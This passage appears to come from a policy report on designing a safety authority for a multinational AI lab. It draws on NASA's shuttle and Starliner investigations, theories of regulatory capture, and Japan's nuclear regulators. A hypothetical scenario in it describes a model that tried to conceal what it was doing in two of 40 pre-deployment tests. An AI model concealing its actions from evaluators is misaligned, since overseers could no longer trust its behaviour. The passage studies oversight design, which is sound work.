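The safety authority depends on workers' alarms, which are among its few sources of information that management does not filter. A sudden fall in alarms may mean that workers have stopped reporting problems. Staff will be more willing to report if they know who will read the reports. The National Academies' *Current Systems for Worker Responses to Unsafe Conditions, Worker Interventions, and Reporting* (2018) describes concerns in the offshore industry that regulators or the public could obtain safety data, and mentions a US law that protects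 data collected by federal statistical agencies. In a joint lab, the safety authority could keep individual reports and give member governments only the technical findings, so that no ministry could find out which of its nationals had stopped a run.

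## Whether independence on paper changed decisions at NASA

The four views first disagree about whether formal independence changes decisions under deadline pressure. NASA offers an unusually long record on this. Since 1986, outsiders have repeatedly told the agency that its safety staff depended too much on the programmes they checked, and it has reorganized that staff several times. Investigations into three of its failures, those of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* and of Boeing's Starliner capsule, reconstructed who had raised concerns and what managers did about them.

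### A safety office without authority

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. On a conference call with NASA the night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to the advice. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

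The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office whose head would report to the Administrator, NASA's chief, and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the new head did not get direct authority, and that safety staff at the field centres, where much of the engineering takes place, still depended on the programmes for funding.

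Early reviewers were fairly satisfied. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 39 recommendations in the commission's report. Its *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987) concluded that NASA had met the intent of each one or was working on it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, wrote in the late 1980s that the office had made much progress towards being "essentially independent". The office's staff could now sign off design reviews, test results and launch criteria.

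GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) reports that the centres' safety organizations had about $124 million that year, more than 90% of it from the projects they oversaw or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. At the Marshall centre, the headquarters safety office supplied only $1.1 million of the safety organization's $13.4 million, and earmarked it for specific tasks. Officials at the Johnson centre said the space station's project office had underfunded safety work and then refused to pay more.

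Even so, GAO found no case in which this dependence had made the safety staff less effective. The Columbia board later mistakenly quoted the audit as concluding that NASA had no independent and effective safety organization. In the sentence it quoted, GAO was summarizing what the Rogers Commission had said about NASA before the *Challenger* accident.

NASA declined to centralize safety funding. It argued that project managers were responsible for every aspect of their projects, including safety, and might leave safety decisions to headquarters if headquarters funded them. NASA made this argument for an accountable decision-maker four years after losing a crew. GAO lists both of its recommendations as closed and not implemented.

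Reviews over the next decade reached different conclusions. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) credited NASA with an open culture that encouraged people to raise safety concerns. That year NASA began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, and it gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. After several close calls, an independent team reported in 1999 that the safety organization was not independent enough and that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk. In March 2001 NASA's Inspector General published an audit, reproduced by SpaceNews (2001), which found that the shuttle's own component programmes, such as those for the orbiter and the engines, still funded Johnson's shuttle safety division.

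In July 2002 a 14-member task force proposed a stronger arrangement in which each shuttle launch would need three "keys", one each for NASA, the contractor and an independent safety function, so the safety function could stop any launch. NASA had not acted on the idea when *Columbia* took off six months later.

### What the safety staff did during Columbia's last flight

During *Columbia*'s launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers assessing the damage asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit, which could have shown that the crew was in danger, but the programme's managers refused. The engineers then had to show the danger without photographs, and they relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. On 1 February the damaged wing failed during re-entry and the crew of seven died.

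Safety staff belonged to the damage team, the engineering support room and the management team that ran the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had been largely silent in all three, and blamed this on their lack of resources and expertise independent of the programme. One official at Johnson held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work before each launch.

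The board thought NASA's organization had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It traced the organizational cause to the programme's history and culture, including tight budgets, schedule pressure, a habit of treating an experimental vehicle as routine, and an informal chain of command that bypassed the agency's rules. The programme controlled the schedule, costs, technical requirements and waivers, so the same managers could relieve schedule and cost pressure by relaxing requirements or granting waivers.

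A third key probably would not have saved *Columbia*. The headquarters safety office already signed the certificate of flight readiness before each launch, and another signature would have added little unless the person signing had analysts of their own. Those analysts could have found flaws in the programme's case for continuing to fly after foam struck a booster two flights earlier, a rationale that the head of *Columbia*'s mission management team later called "lousy". But a launch veto was no help once the shuttle was in orbit, when the engineers needed someone with the authority to order photographs. The board called the three-key process imperfect and wanted an independent safety function that could also intervene after launch.

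### Owning a requirement and auditing it

The board's main organizational proposal was an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements. An auditor checks whether a programme meets its requirements, while an owner decides what they are and who may depart from them. Suppose an AI lab requires a model to pass 100 security tests before internal use, and the model passes 97. An auditor reports the three failures. If the lab's director owns the requirement, she can lower it to 95, and the next audit will find that the lab has complied. If the safety authority owns it, the lab has to fix the model or persuade the authority that 97 is enough.

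Waivers had become routine in the shuttle programme. NASA listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in the past ten years, though an auditor could still have found the paperwork in order for every one.

Under the board's recommendation, the technical authority would at least:

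- set the technical standards and be the only body that could waive them
- decide what counted as an anomaly
- own the system for reporting hazards and analysing failures
- look for trends and risks, including those that arise when parts of the shuttle interact
- verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch
- approve the plan for recertifying the ageing shuttles.

Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted auditing to continue, with the headquarters safety office in direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

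Deciding what counts as an anomaly was one of the most important of these duties. Over 22 years of flights, managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and the programme did not always record them as anomalies. A joint lab should not leave this decision to its technical teams or, as CERN does, to its director.

### What the Navy comparison can support

The board took the idea from the US Navy, whose SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines can resist flooding and recover from it. The programme began two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. A programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs agreement from both the body that owns the requirement and a separate body that verifies compliance. Waivers are rare, and budget cuts hardly affect the programme.

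The director of Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, serves for at least eight years, longer than most of the officials who might seek favors stay in their posts. The organization insists on hearing minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, its managers have to do the critical questioning themselves. By 2003 the nuclear fleet had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA had no comparable training based on its own disasters.

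Naval Reactors complicates the case for an outside regulator, because it researches, designs, builds and tests the reactors whose safety it controls. It is independent of the fleet, which operates the ships and has missions to complete. If it is a good example to follow, a joint lab should care more about whether its safety experts are responsible for meeting a release date than whether they help build AI models.

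But the board chose these programmes because they had succeeded, and it did not look for organizations that failed despite having an independent technical authority. The Navy also had long experience with fairly similar machines, strict training and steady funding, any of which could account for much of its record.

The board's only figures on the effect of independent review are for rocket launches. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, verifies launches for the US Air Force. It follows each rocket from the first design requirements to post-flight analysis, and has its own laboratories. The board attributes a failure rate of 2.9% to this process, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

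The figures do not isolate the effect of independent review, because the Air Force and commercial customers may have differed in the rockets they used, the number of new designs they flew and the amount of testing they paid for. The figures also come from a briefing at the Aerospace Corporation by one of its staff, so the reviewer was in effect rating its own work. The board does not give the number of launches, but the percentages would fit one failure in 34 launches against six in 41. If seven failures fell at random among those 75 launches, the group of 34 would have at most one about 9% of the time. Independent review probably prevents some failures, but these figures do not justify expecting it to cut them by four-fifths.

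### Warrants, technical authorities and dissent

NASA's first attempt, in January 2005, followed the board's recommendation closely. The chief engineer became the independent technical authority and issued warrants to individual engineers, who each controlled the requirements and waivers for one system or engineering discipline. Within about a year, a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced this scheme with one that worked through the centres' regular engineering departments. This brought the authority closer to the people who knew the hardware, but also to centres that want work from the programmes.

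NASA's Administrator now delegates authority along two lines. One goes to programme managers, who are responsible for cost and schedule. The other goes to technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, whom NASA pays independently of the programmes. When a decision leaves a significant safety risk, the relevant technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the programme manager must formally accept it. If the risk is to human life, the people who would bear it must also consent.

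An engineer who disagrees with a decision can ask for a formal dissent. Both sides set out the facts they agree on and the reasons for their positions. If they cannot settle the matter, it moves up both lines of authority, one level at a time, and can reach the Administrator. In 2003 NASA also opened the Engineering and Safety Center, which can run its own tests on a programme's problems but only gives advice.

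The first serious test came in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both declared themselves "no-go" for the shuttle *Discovery*'s July launch because foam might still come off the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch. The two officials did not appeal because they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle and the crew could shelter on the space station. *Discovery* returned safely. The officials' independence let them object in front of their superiors and keep their jobs, but it did not change the decision.

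The shuttle's later record is weak evidence about whether the reform worked. Two of the first 113 flights, up to and including *Columbia*'s last, ended in disaster. The programme completed its remaining 22 flights without a loss, but it would have had about a two-in-three chance of doing so even if the risk had stayed the same.

### Starliner's launch and return

In 2014 NASA gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts to the space station. Boeing's Starliner had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. *We failed them* (2026), The Space Review's account of NASA's later investigation, reports that tests before 2019 had already shown the thrusters could get hotter than the conditions for which Boeing had qualified them. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation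 reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, the propulsion system also lacked the backup that NASA required for leaving orbit. This flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

The technical authorities existed throughout this period, and NASA launched anyway. NASA's hands-off approach at the start of the programme, which the investigators named as the first root cause, helps to explain why, because it left the agency without enough data to judge the spacecraft. The other root causes were weak systems engineering at Boeing and a culture at NASA of accepting more risk because the agency wanted two companies able to fly crews. The schedule can't have helped either, since the programme was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the flight.

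Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether the two should return to Earth on Starliner.

The programme's leaders and Boeing leaned towards yes. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces the investigators' account of the dispute. Technical authorities, the station programme and the flight operations staff felt that the leaders undervalued or ignored their views. It took "governance intervention", presumably by officials above the programme, to get more analysis before the final decision. One person asked why anyone should bother to object when the man in charge already knew what he wanted. Some interviewees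 also felt, as in 2003, that they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe.

In August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. On the way down, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving only one for that direction of control. According to the investigators, losing that one as well would have killed anyone on board. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, said problems on the return flight confirmed "the wisdom of the decision". Starliner landed safely, so a crew would probably have survived, but NASA would have taken a much greater risk than necessary.

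This is the best evidence in NASA's record that people outside a programme can change its decision. It is hard to tell how much the technical authorities contributed, because the station programme and flight operations also objected. NASA could also bring the astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule, as it did the following March. *Columbia*'s managers had believed nothing could be done for the crew, so they had little reason to look for damage. A safety authority in an AI lab will probably find it easier to get a model withdrawn if an older one can do the work.

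### Who decides that something has gone wrong

Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel sat in on the Starliner discussions and, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Praises NASA’s Response To Starliner CFT Anomalies* (2024), saw a "healthy safety culture" that allowed people to express diverse views. The investigators, who conducted 66 interviews, heard about yelling in meetings and people who had stopped speaking up. Both accounts may be partly right, since the investigators found that the discussions improved later in the mission. But the panel members could not have heard objections in the meetings from people who had decided not to raise them.

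The panel later became more critical. Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess* quotes panel member Charlie Precourt as saying that, because NASA did not declare a mishap during the flight, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. The Columbia board had wanted an independent body to decide what counted as an anomaly, but two decades later NASA still lacked a reliable way to make that first decision.

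In February 2026, NASA's new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, finally put Starliner's crewed test flight in the agency's most serious mishap category. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that he said the costs had exceeded the $2 million threshold a hundredfold, and that he found the failures of leadership and decision-making more troubling than the hardware. In June, Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that the next flight, without a crew, might still be a year away.

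The panel's annual report for 2025 came out six days after the investigation. NASA lists the timely declaration of mishaps among the report's main recommendations. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) summarizes the panel's four conditions for a working technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards for every programme, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. A founding treaty can secure independence fairly well and common standards to some extent, but resources and leaders' support depend on what happens after it is signed. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel warned that budget cuts were reducing NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960 and weakening its technical oversight. A technical authority that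 loses its best engineers may miss design flaws even if it keeps all its formal powers.

### What each view can take from NASA

The loss of *Columbia* is a strong argument for taking control of waivers away from the people who have to meet the schedule, and supporters of a binding veto can fairly cite it. They have less evidence for the veto itself. Requiring the safety office's signature did not prevent the loss of *Columbia*, and in 2006 the Administrator overrode two refusals without disaster. NASA's history suggests that a joint lab should give its safety authority its own analysts and control over standards and waivers before deciding how many votes a veto requires.

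Supporters of an accountable decision-maker can point to *Discovery* in 2006 and Starliner's return, when experts pressed their objections and NASA's leaders decided. But for weeks in the summer of 2024, people did not know who would make the decision about Starliner. Accountability also did not make the shuttle's managers more careful in 2003, although NASA had relied on it when rejecting GAO's advice.

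Advocates of an outside regulator can argue that NASA kept repairing an internal system that had the same weakness each time. The record of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel gives them little support, because the panel was outside the programmes and still gave reassuring assessments in 1996 and 2024. But the panel could only advise, and it lacked the staff and legal powers of a nuclear regulator. No outside body could refuse NASA permission to fly the shuttle, so these cases cannot show what one with that power would have done.

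Any worker's right to stop the work was the weakest safeguard, because at NASA it existed only on paper. During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers worried about the landing gear worked after hours to simulate a landing with blown tyres, apparently because they were reluctant to raise the matter officially. Even a real right to stop the work would not have been enough, since the shuttle was already in orbit and had to come down. The engineers needed a right to demand evidence. Under such a right in an AI lab, an engineer with doubts about a model could require another test, and the safety authority would pay for the computing time.

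## Capture by lab management and capture by member states

NASA's safety staff faced pressure mainly from the programmes they checked. A safety authority in a joint lab would face it from both the lab's management, which would want its models approved, and member states, any of which might want the authority to speed the lab up or slow it down. Scholars have studied pressure from the organisations being checked for decades, mostly in the regulation of private industry, and their work also helps with understanding pressure from member states.

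### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it mainly for their own benefit. A licensing rule, for example, can keep newcomers out of a trade. The existing firms each gain a lot and will fight for the rule, while the cost is spread over customers who hardly notice it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now closely associate the article with that idea.

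Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes capture far too easy to find, because almost any rule benefits somebody. They would call a regulator captured only if a critic can show three things:

1. what the public interest required, stated so that evidence could prove it wrong
2. that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
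3. that the industry deliberately pushed for this, effectively enough to explain a good part of the change.

Few accusations of capture meet this standard. In their view, the accusation that the US Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-defunct regulator, ran a cartel for the airlines comes closest, but even there the third step remains unproven. Showing that a safety authority approved ten training runs in a row would not meet the standard either, because all ten might have been safe.

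Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two directions of capture. In the one Stigler worried about, firms use regulation to hold back competitors. In "corrosive" capture, firms get the rules weakened or left unenforced. A lab's management would mostly want corrosive capture, but a member state might want either.

Capture can also work through a shared outlook. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" increasingly as it got older. Carpenter and Moss warn that his prediction doesn't prove that it did. In their book, James Kwak uses the term cultural capture for the process in which regulators adopt the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. Under the strict test, this counts as capture only if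 the industry intended it. That rule is sensible for accusing somebody, but a lab's designers should worry about a shared outlook whether or not anyone intended it, because the same unsafe runs would go ahead.

### Dividing a regulator's powers

One possible remedy is to give no single regulator all the power. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, analyse this mathematically, assuming that regulators are willing to make secret deals with the firm they oversee. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

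1. A government cannot see everything a firm does, so it relies on a regulator to monitor the firm.
2. The regulator might agree to hide what he finds in return for a favour.
3. To prevent this, the government must make honesty at least as rewarding as the deal.
4. If it splits the tasks and the means of monitoring between two regulators, each has less room to make a deal.
5. Preventing deals then becomes easier, and society is better off.

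The council may be able to spend less on rewards for honesty if inspectors don't know what their colleagues have found. Suppose one bad safety finding would cost a lab $4 million in delays, and two would cost it $10 million. A single inspector who had found both could demand up to $10 million for his silence. If two inspectors had each found one, neither would know whether the other had found anything. To be sure that the lab would accept, each could demand at most $4 million, the value of his silence if there were no second finding. The council would then have to offer $8 million in total instead of $10 million. In practice, the lab would more likely offer an inspector a job than cash.

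The result holds only for what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. In the example, an inspector willing to gamble might demand $6 million, hoping that the other inspector had found something too. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds in a related model that having two regulators reduces the firm's profit from its private information, but also reduces economic efficiency.

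A more basic limit for an AI lab is that the argument concerns only secret bargains. If both regulators trained at the same few companies and believe in the same project, they may make the same mistake without any bargain.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated. NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power and had the final say on licences. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes the government's 2004 assurance that the law "substantially separated" NISA's functions from those of bodies that promoted nuclear energy. In 2007, an IAEA review mission commended Japan for updating its legal framework.

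In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up a commission with the power to demand documents. After interviewing 1,167 people, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) called the accident "manmade" and NISA's independence from politicians, the promoting ministries and the operators "a mockery". Its findings included the following:

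- NISA told operators that they need not plan for a plant losing all its power, and then asked them to write the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence from NISA.
- From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but gave it no specific instructions.
- TEPCO was supposed to finish checking the plant against new earthquake guidelines by June 2009, and privately moved the deadline to January 2016. When the earthquake came, it had made none of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that later melted down.

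The commission attributes the capture more to shared interests than to bribes. NISA and the operators had both assured the public that nuclear power was safe. Any new requirement would suggest that the old plants were not, which might lead to lawsuits or shutdowns. When the regulators began to favour binding rules on severe accidents in 2010, the operators lobbied hard to delay them through the Federation of Electric Power Companies.

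Careers also tied government and industry together. The National Research Council describes *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven", in which retired officials took jobs in industry, and *amaagari*, "ascent to heaven", in which industry experts moved into government. NISA had too few full-time experts to write detailed rules, so it relied heavily on retired or active engineers from nuclear companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) considered industry experts irreplaceable but judged that NISA had probably come to rely on them too much. It added that legislation alone could not produce a new generation of independent experts.

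This evidence meets Carpenter and Moss's test better than most. NISA knew of specific dangers and postponed acting on them while the industry lobbied for delay. It is less clear how much of the failure the industry caused. NISA was under pressure from both TEPCO and METI, which had its own reasons to keep reactors running. The commission found that TEPCO obeyed and relied on METI.

### The regulator that replaced it

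After the accident, Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is attached to the environment ministry and has more legal independence than NISA had. The parliamentary commission had asked for a "no-return rule" without exceptions. The government moved to bar senior regulators from later working at METI and to limit their moves into the industry, so that they would have less to gain from pleasing either.

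Expertise was harder to create. Kenzo Oshima, who had sat on the parliamentary commission, became an NRA commissioner. Almost three years after the accident, he wrote in *A Fresh Start of Nuclear Safety Regulation and International Perspective* that the NRA's staffing urgently needed strengthening. In 2016 an IAEA team found that regulation had improved but that inspections and staff competence were still weak. According to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), a Japanese regulator who helped the team said that the IAEA had raised the inspection problem in 2007 and Japan had never acted on it. Insurance Journal (2016) reports that inspectors tended to work through a checklist of minimum requirements, and that the NRA planned new laws and more staff.

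Critics have since faulted the NRA from both sides. A ten-year review of the accident, published by the International House of Japan, argues that the NRA's one-sided demands restrict dialogue with operators and that it should consider how they can stay in business. CNIC, an anti-nuclear campaign group, objects that the NRA's licensing department includes staff on loan from the companies it regulates. Both criticisms could be true, since a regulator can be strict with applicants and still need their engineers.

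Chubu Electric then committed fraud at its Hamaoka plant, on a coast where Japan expects a very large earthquake. When the company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors there, it had to estimate the worst shaking they might face. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees picked the seismic wave they wanted, then chose 19 others that made it look average. The company told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of waves and used the one closest to the average.

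Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* dates Chubu Electric's selection of earthquake data to 2018. According to Kyodo's *Nuclear plant operator may have misused quake data for restart*, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) largely approved the resulting estimate in September 2023 and learned of the problem only in February 2025, from a whistleblower. The Associated Press' *Japan's nuclear watchdog halts plant's reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026) reports that the NRA scrapped the review in January 2026, although the government wanted more reactors running.

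Outside lawyers later found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) adds that the staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data. On 1 December, Xinhua relayed Japanese media reports that NRA officials had put the violation in the worst of four categories.

The NRA doesn't look captured in this case, because it acted against the company once it confirmed the fraud. Its independence helped it respond to the fraud but not discover it. An AI lab could cheat in the same way by running a dangerous-capability test 20 times and presenting the mildest result as typical. The safety authority could prevent this by deciding which runs count before anyone sees the results.

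### How the two captors would work

A joint lab's management would influence the safety authority every day. Management would prepare the safety cases, so it would choose which results the authority sees first. It could also offer the authority's staff some of the best jobs in the field. The staff would share a workplace and a mission with management, and supporters of an outside regulator argue that this makes it harder for the staff to refuse a run.

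Member states would have less daily contact with the authority than lab management would, but stronger means of influencing it. They could appoint compliant members, send staff whose promotion depends on a ministry at home, or withhold money. A state could also deny a member of the authority a security clearance, which would prevent them from reading the file on a model's cyber capabilities. It could also threaten to leave the lab. Carpenter and Moss discuss models of capture by threat, in which a regulator wants to serve the public but gives in for fear of political or legal retaliation. A state that supplied a third of the lab's processors could make such a threat without offering the authority anything.

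It is harder to say when a member state's influence amounts to capture, because the states own the lab and are entitled to direct it. Openly persuading the council to relax a test is ordinary politics, even if it is unwise, but privately telling an evaluator on loan to the authority to overlook a failed test is capture.

Openness therefore matters. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, consider a regulator who may identify with the industry, and note that a public hearing gives watchdog groups a chance to change a proposed rule. Governments can remove such checks. President Trump's dismissal of a US nuclear commissioner was public, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance reports that commissioners' votes on draft rules are no longer public under a new White House review process. Much of a joint lab's work would be secret, so the other member states would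 have to act as the watchdogs.

### One training run and two rival members

Suppose a lab has finished pre-training a model. In two of 40 tests, the model tried to conceal what it was doing. The evaluators think six more weeks of testing would show whether this is serious. The leading member state believes that a rival outside the lab will have a similar model in two months, and wants to go ahead at once. A lagging member state expects the leader's companies to benefit first, and wants the work to stop.

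The leading member state could push the safety authority towards recklessness. For example, it could give the board a secret estimate of the rival's progress that the other members cannot check. The evaluators it has lent could blame the two bad results on flaws in the tests, and its officials could mention that they may need their processors at home next year. The board might then drop the extra tests.

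The lagging member could push the same body towards obstruction. Its evaluators could ask for the six weeks, then for another round, without ever saying which result would satisfy them, and six months later there would still be no decision. This resembles the capture Stigler described, in which firms use a regulator to hold back competitors.

Both members would argue in terms of safety, and both might be partly right, since the rival may be less careful and the model may be dangerous. Nobody could identify capture from the decision alone, so Carpenter and Moss's third step, evidence of deliberate pressure, matters here too.

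The voting rule affects which member has the easier task. On the seven-member board discussed earlier, the lagging member has the easier task because a model needs five votes to pass a checkpoint, so three members can block it. If stopping a run already under way also took five votes, the advantage would be reversed, because three members could keep a dangerous run going. If a stop took four votes, each side would need four.

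The leader would probably also have an ally in management, which has a deadline to meet. Their alliance would resemble that of METI and TEPCO, which is a reason to make stopping easier than proceeding. To limit obstruction, the board could require anyone who asks for more tests to specify in advance which results would settle the question. Anyone who votes to proceed should have to address the failed tests in writing.

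### Safeguards that help the other captor

Many protections against one captor make the safety authority more dependent on the other.

| Safeguard | Whose influence it reduces | Whose influence it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| States appoint the authority's members | The director's | States that choose loyal nationals |
| National agencies lend staff for a few years | Management's, since careers continue elsewhere | The agencies that decide on promotions |
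| Staff spend their whole careers at the lab | The home governments' | Management, through friendships and later jobs |
| The council pays for the authority | Management's | The largest contributors |
| National security services vet the staff | Management's, over who may see secret files | States that can refuse a clearance |

A safety authority that no council of member states could question might come to side with the people it works beside at the lab. Carpenter and Moss observe that when an agency weakens its own rules, the cause is in many cases greater independence from the legislature.

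Hiring only people who have never worked for an AI company might not prevent capture by management. These staff would have few ties to the lab, but like NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator, they might lack the knowledge to challenge the lab's engineers. The authority needs experts who can run their own tests, and a rule that bars them from jobs in the lab's management or its sponsoring ministries for some years after they leave.

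Lab management is probably more likely than member states to capture the safety authority in ordinary times, because its influence is constant and requires no planning. Member states are more dangerous when a decision could change the balance of power between them. The evidence about management is also better, since the Japanese inquiry documented how a regulator can be weakened by those it oversees, while the argument that member states could capture the authority relies more on analogy.

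Japan's experience counts against leaving safety decisions to one accountable authority, because there that authority was the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which had promoted the nuclear plants. Supporters of a single authority can reply that there is little to gain by capturing a safety body that only advises, but management or a powerful state could then pressure the decision-maker instead, or ignore the advice.

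On balance, the danger of capture is a reason to have an outside regulator, provided it works alongside the internal authority and is run by more than one state. Management can more easily capture an internal authority, and governments can more easily capture a regulator run by several countries. If both bodies had to approve a step, anyone who wanted to force through an unsafe model would have to capture both, though capturing either one would be enough to block a safe model. The risk of blocking a safe model is worth accepting before an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights, but not before every routine training run.

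## Appointing and removing members by nationality and merit

The most direct way for a government to capture a safety authority is to choose its members or remove one who refuses to cooperate. International organizations have dealt with both problems since 1945. Their treaties call for the best candidates and for candidates from many countries, and these aims conflict when most of the best candidates come from a few countries.

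### Competence first, geography second

Article 101 of the UN Charter makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring, but it also requires "due regard" for recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The IAEA's Statute has a similar clause but ranks geography more strictly below competence. It also requires the agency to consider how much each member state contributes.

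Read literally, these clauses make geography a tie-breaker. But recruiters can't rank candidates precisely enough to make ties rare, so they have plenty of room to consider nationality.

Nationality is supposed to stop mattering once someone is appointed. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. If states fully trusted that promise, they would have less reason to count their nationals on the staff, but they would still have some, because a secretariat drawn from a few countries tends to work the way those countries do. The General Assembly warned against this "undue predominance of national practices" in 1947.

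### How the UN turns money and membership into posts

Since 1948 the UN has calculated a "desirable range" for each member state, meaning the number of its nationals who should hold certain professional posts. At first only a state's financial contribution counted, but in 1962 the General Assembly added membership and population. The United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018) sets out the formula in use since 1988:

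1. The UN counts the professional posts that its regular budget pays for, leaving out language staff and some others. At the end of 2017 the base figure was 3,600.
2. It divides 40% of them equally among the 193 members, which gives each about 7.5 posts.
3. It distributes 55% in proportion to contributions and 5% in proportion to population.
4. The sum is the midpoint of the state's range. The limits are 15% above and below it, or 4.8 posts if that is more, and the upper limit is never below 14.

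A state that pays 10% of the budget and has 2% of the population would get 7.5 posts for membership, 198 for its contribution and 3.6 for its population. These add up to a midpoint of 209, with a range of about 178 to 240. A tiny state that pays 0.01% of the budget would have a range of about 3 to 14. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the same weights.

In a joint lab with few members, the formula would favor the largest contributor less than dividing posts by budget share would. Suppose five states share 100 posts in the safety authority, and one of them pays half the budget and has a fifth of the combined population. It would get 8 posts for membership, 27.5 for its contribution and 1 for population, for a total of 36 or 37 instead of 50. The formula is less useful for a small board, where a range of 15% either way is less than one seat.

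### What the staffing figures show

The UN's national staffing ranges guide recruitment but do not reserve posts, and many states fall outside them. *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), a report by the UN's budget advisory committee, gives figures for October 2024. China had 152 staff in the relevant posts against a range of 413 to 558, and Japan had 84 against a range of 204 to 276. The United States had 435, more than 100 below its minimum. Kenya had 88 against a maximum of 22, and Italy had 161 against a maximum of 117. A larger financial contribution therefore does not guarantee a state its expected share of staff, even though contributions carry the most weight in the formula for the ranges.

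The number of states within their range rose from 103 to 123 during 2024, according to the Secretary-General's report of the same name, published in October 2025. This rise may not reflect progress, because in January 2024 the UN widened the system to cover 1,289 more posts, which changed both the ranges and the number of staff who counted. Andorra, for example, stopped being unrepresented because the UN began counting a post that one of its nationals held. The report also shows that only 104 people came from outside the UN to fill posts covered by the system that year, and 28 of them were from states already above their range.

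Candidates from underrepresented states had the highest selection rate. The report presents this as evidence that the UN's efforts to balance nationalities are working. That is plausible, but these candidates may also have been stronger than average. The UN would have to compare how well people do the job after it hires them to find out whether the policy lowers the competence of its staff.

Technical organizations have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. ICAO (2025), the UN's civil aviation agency, reports that only 86 of its 193 member states have a national in any of the 284 posts subject to geographical balance. At the end of 2024, it also had 70 "gratis personnel", who work for it without being on its payroll. A joint lab that applied nationality limits only to paid staff could leave out people on loan, whose home ministries may have the most influence over them.

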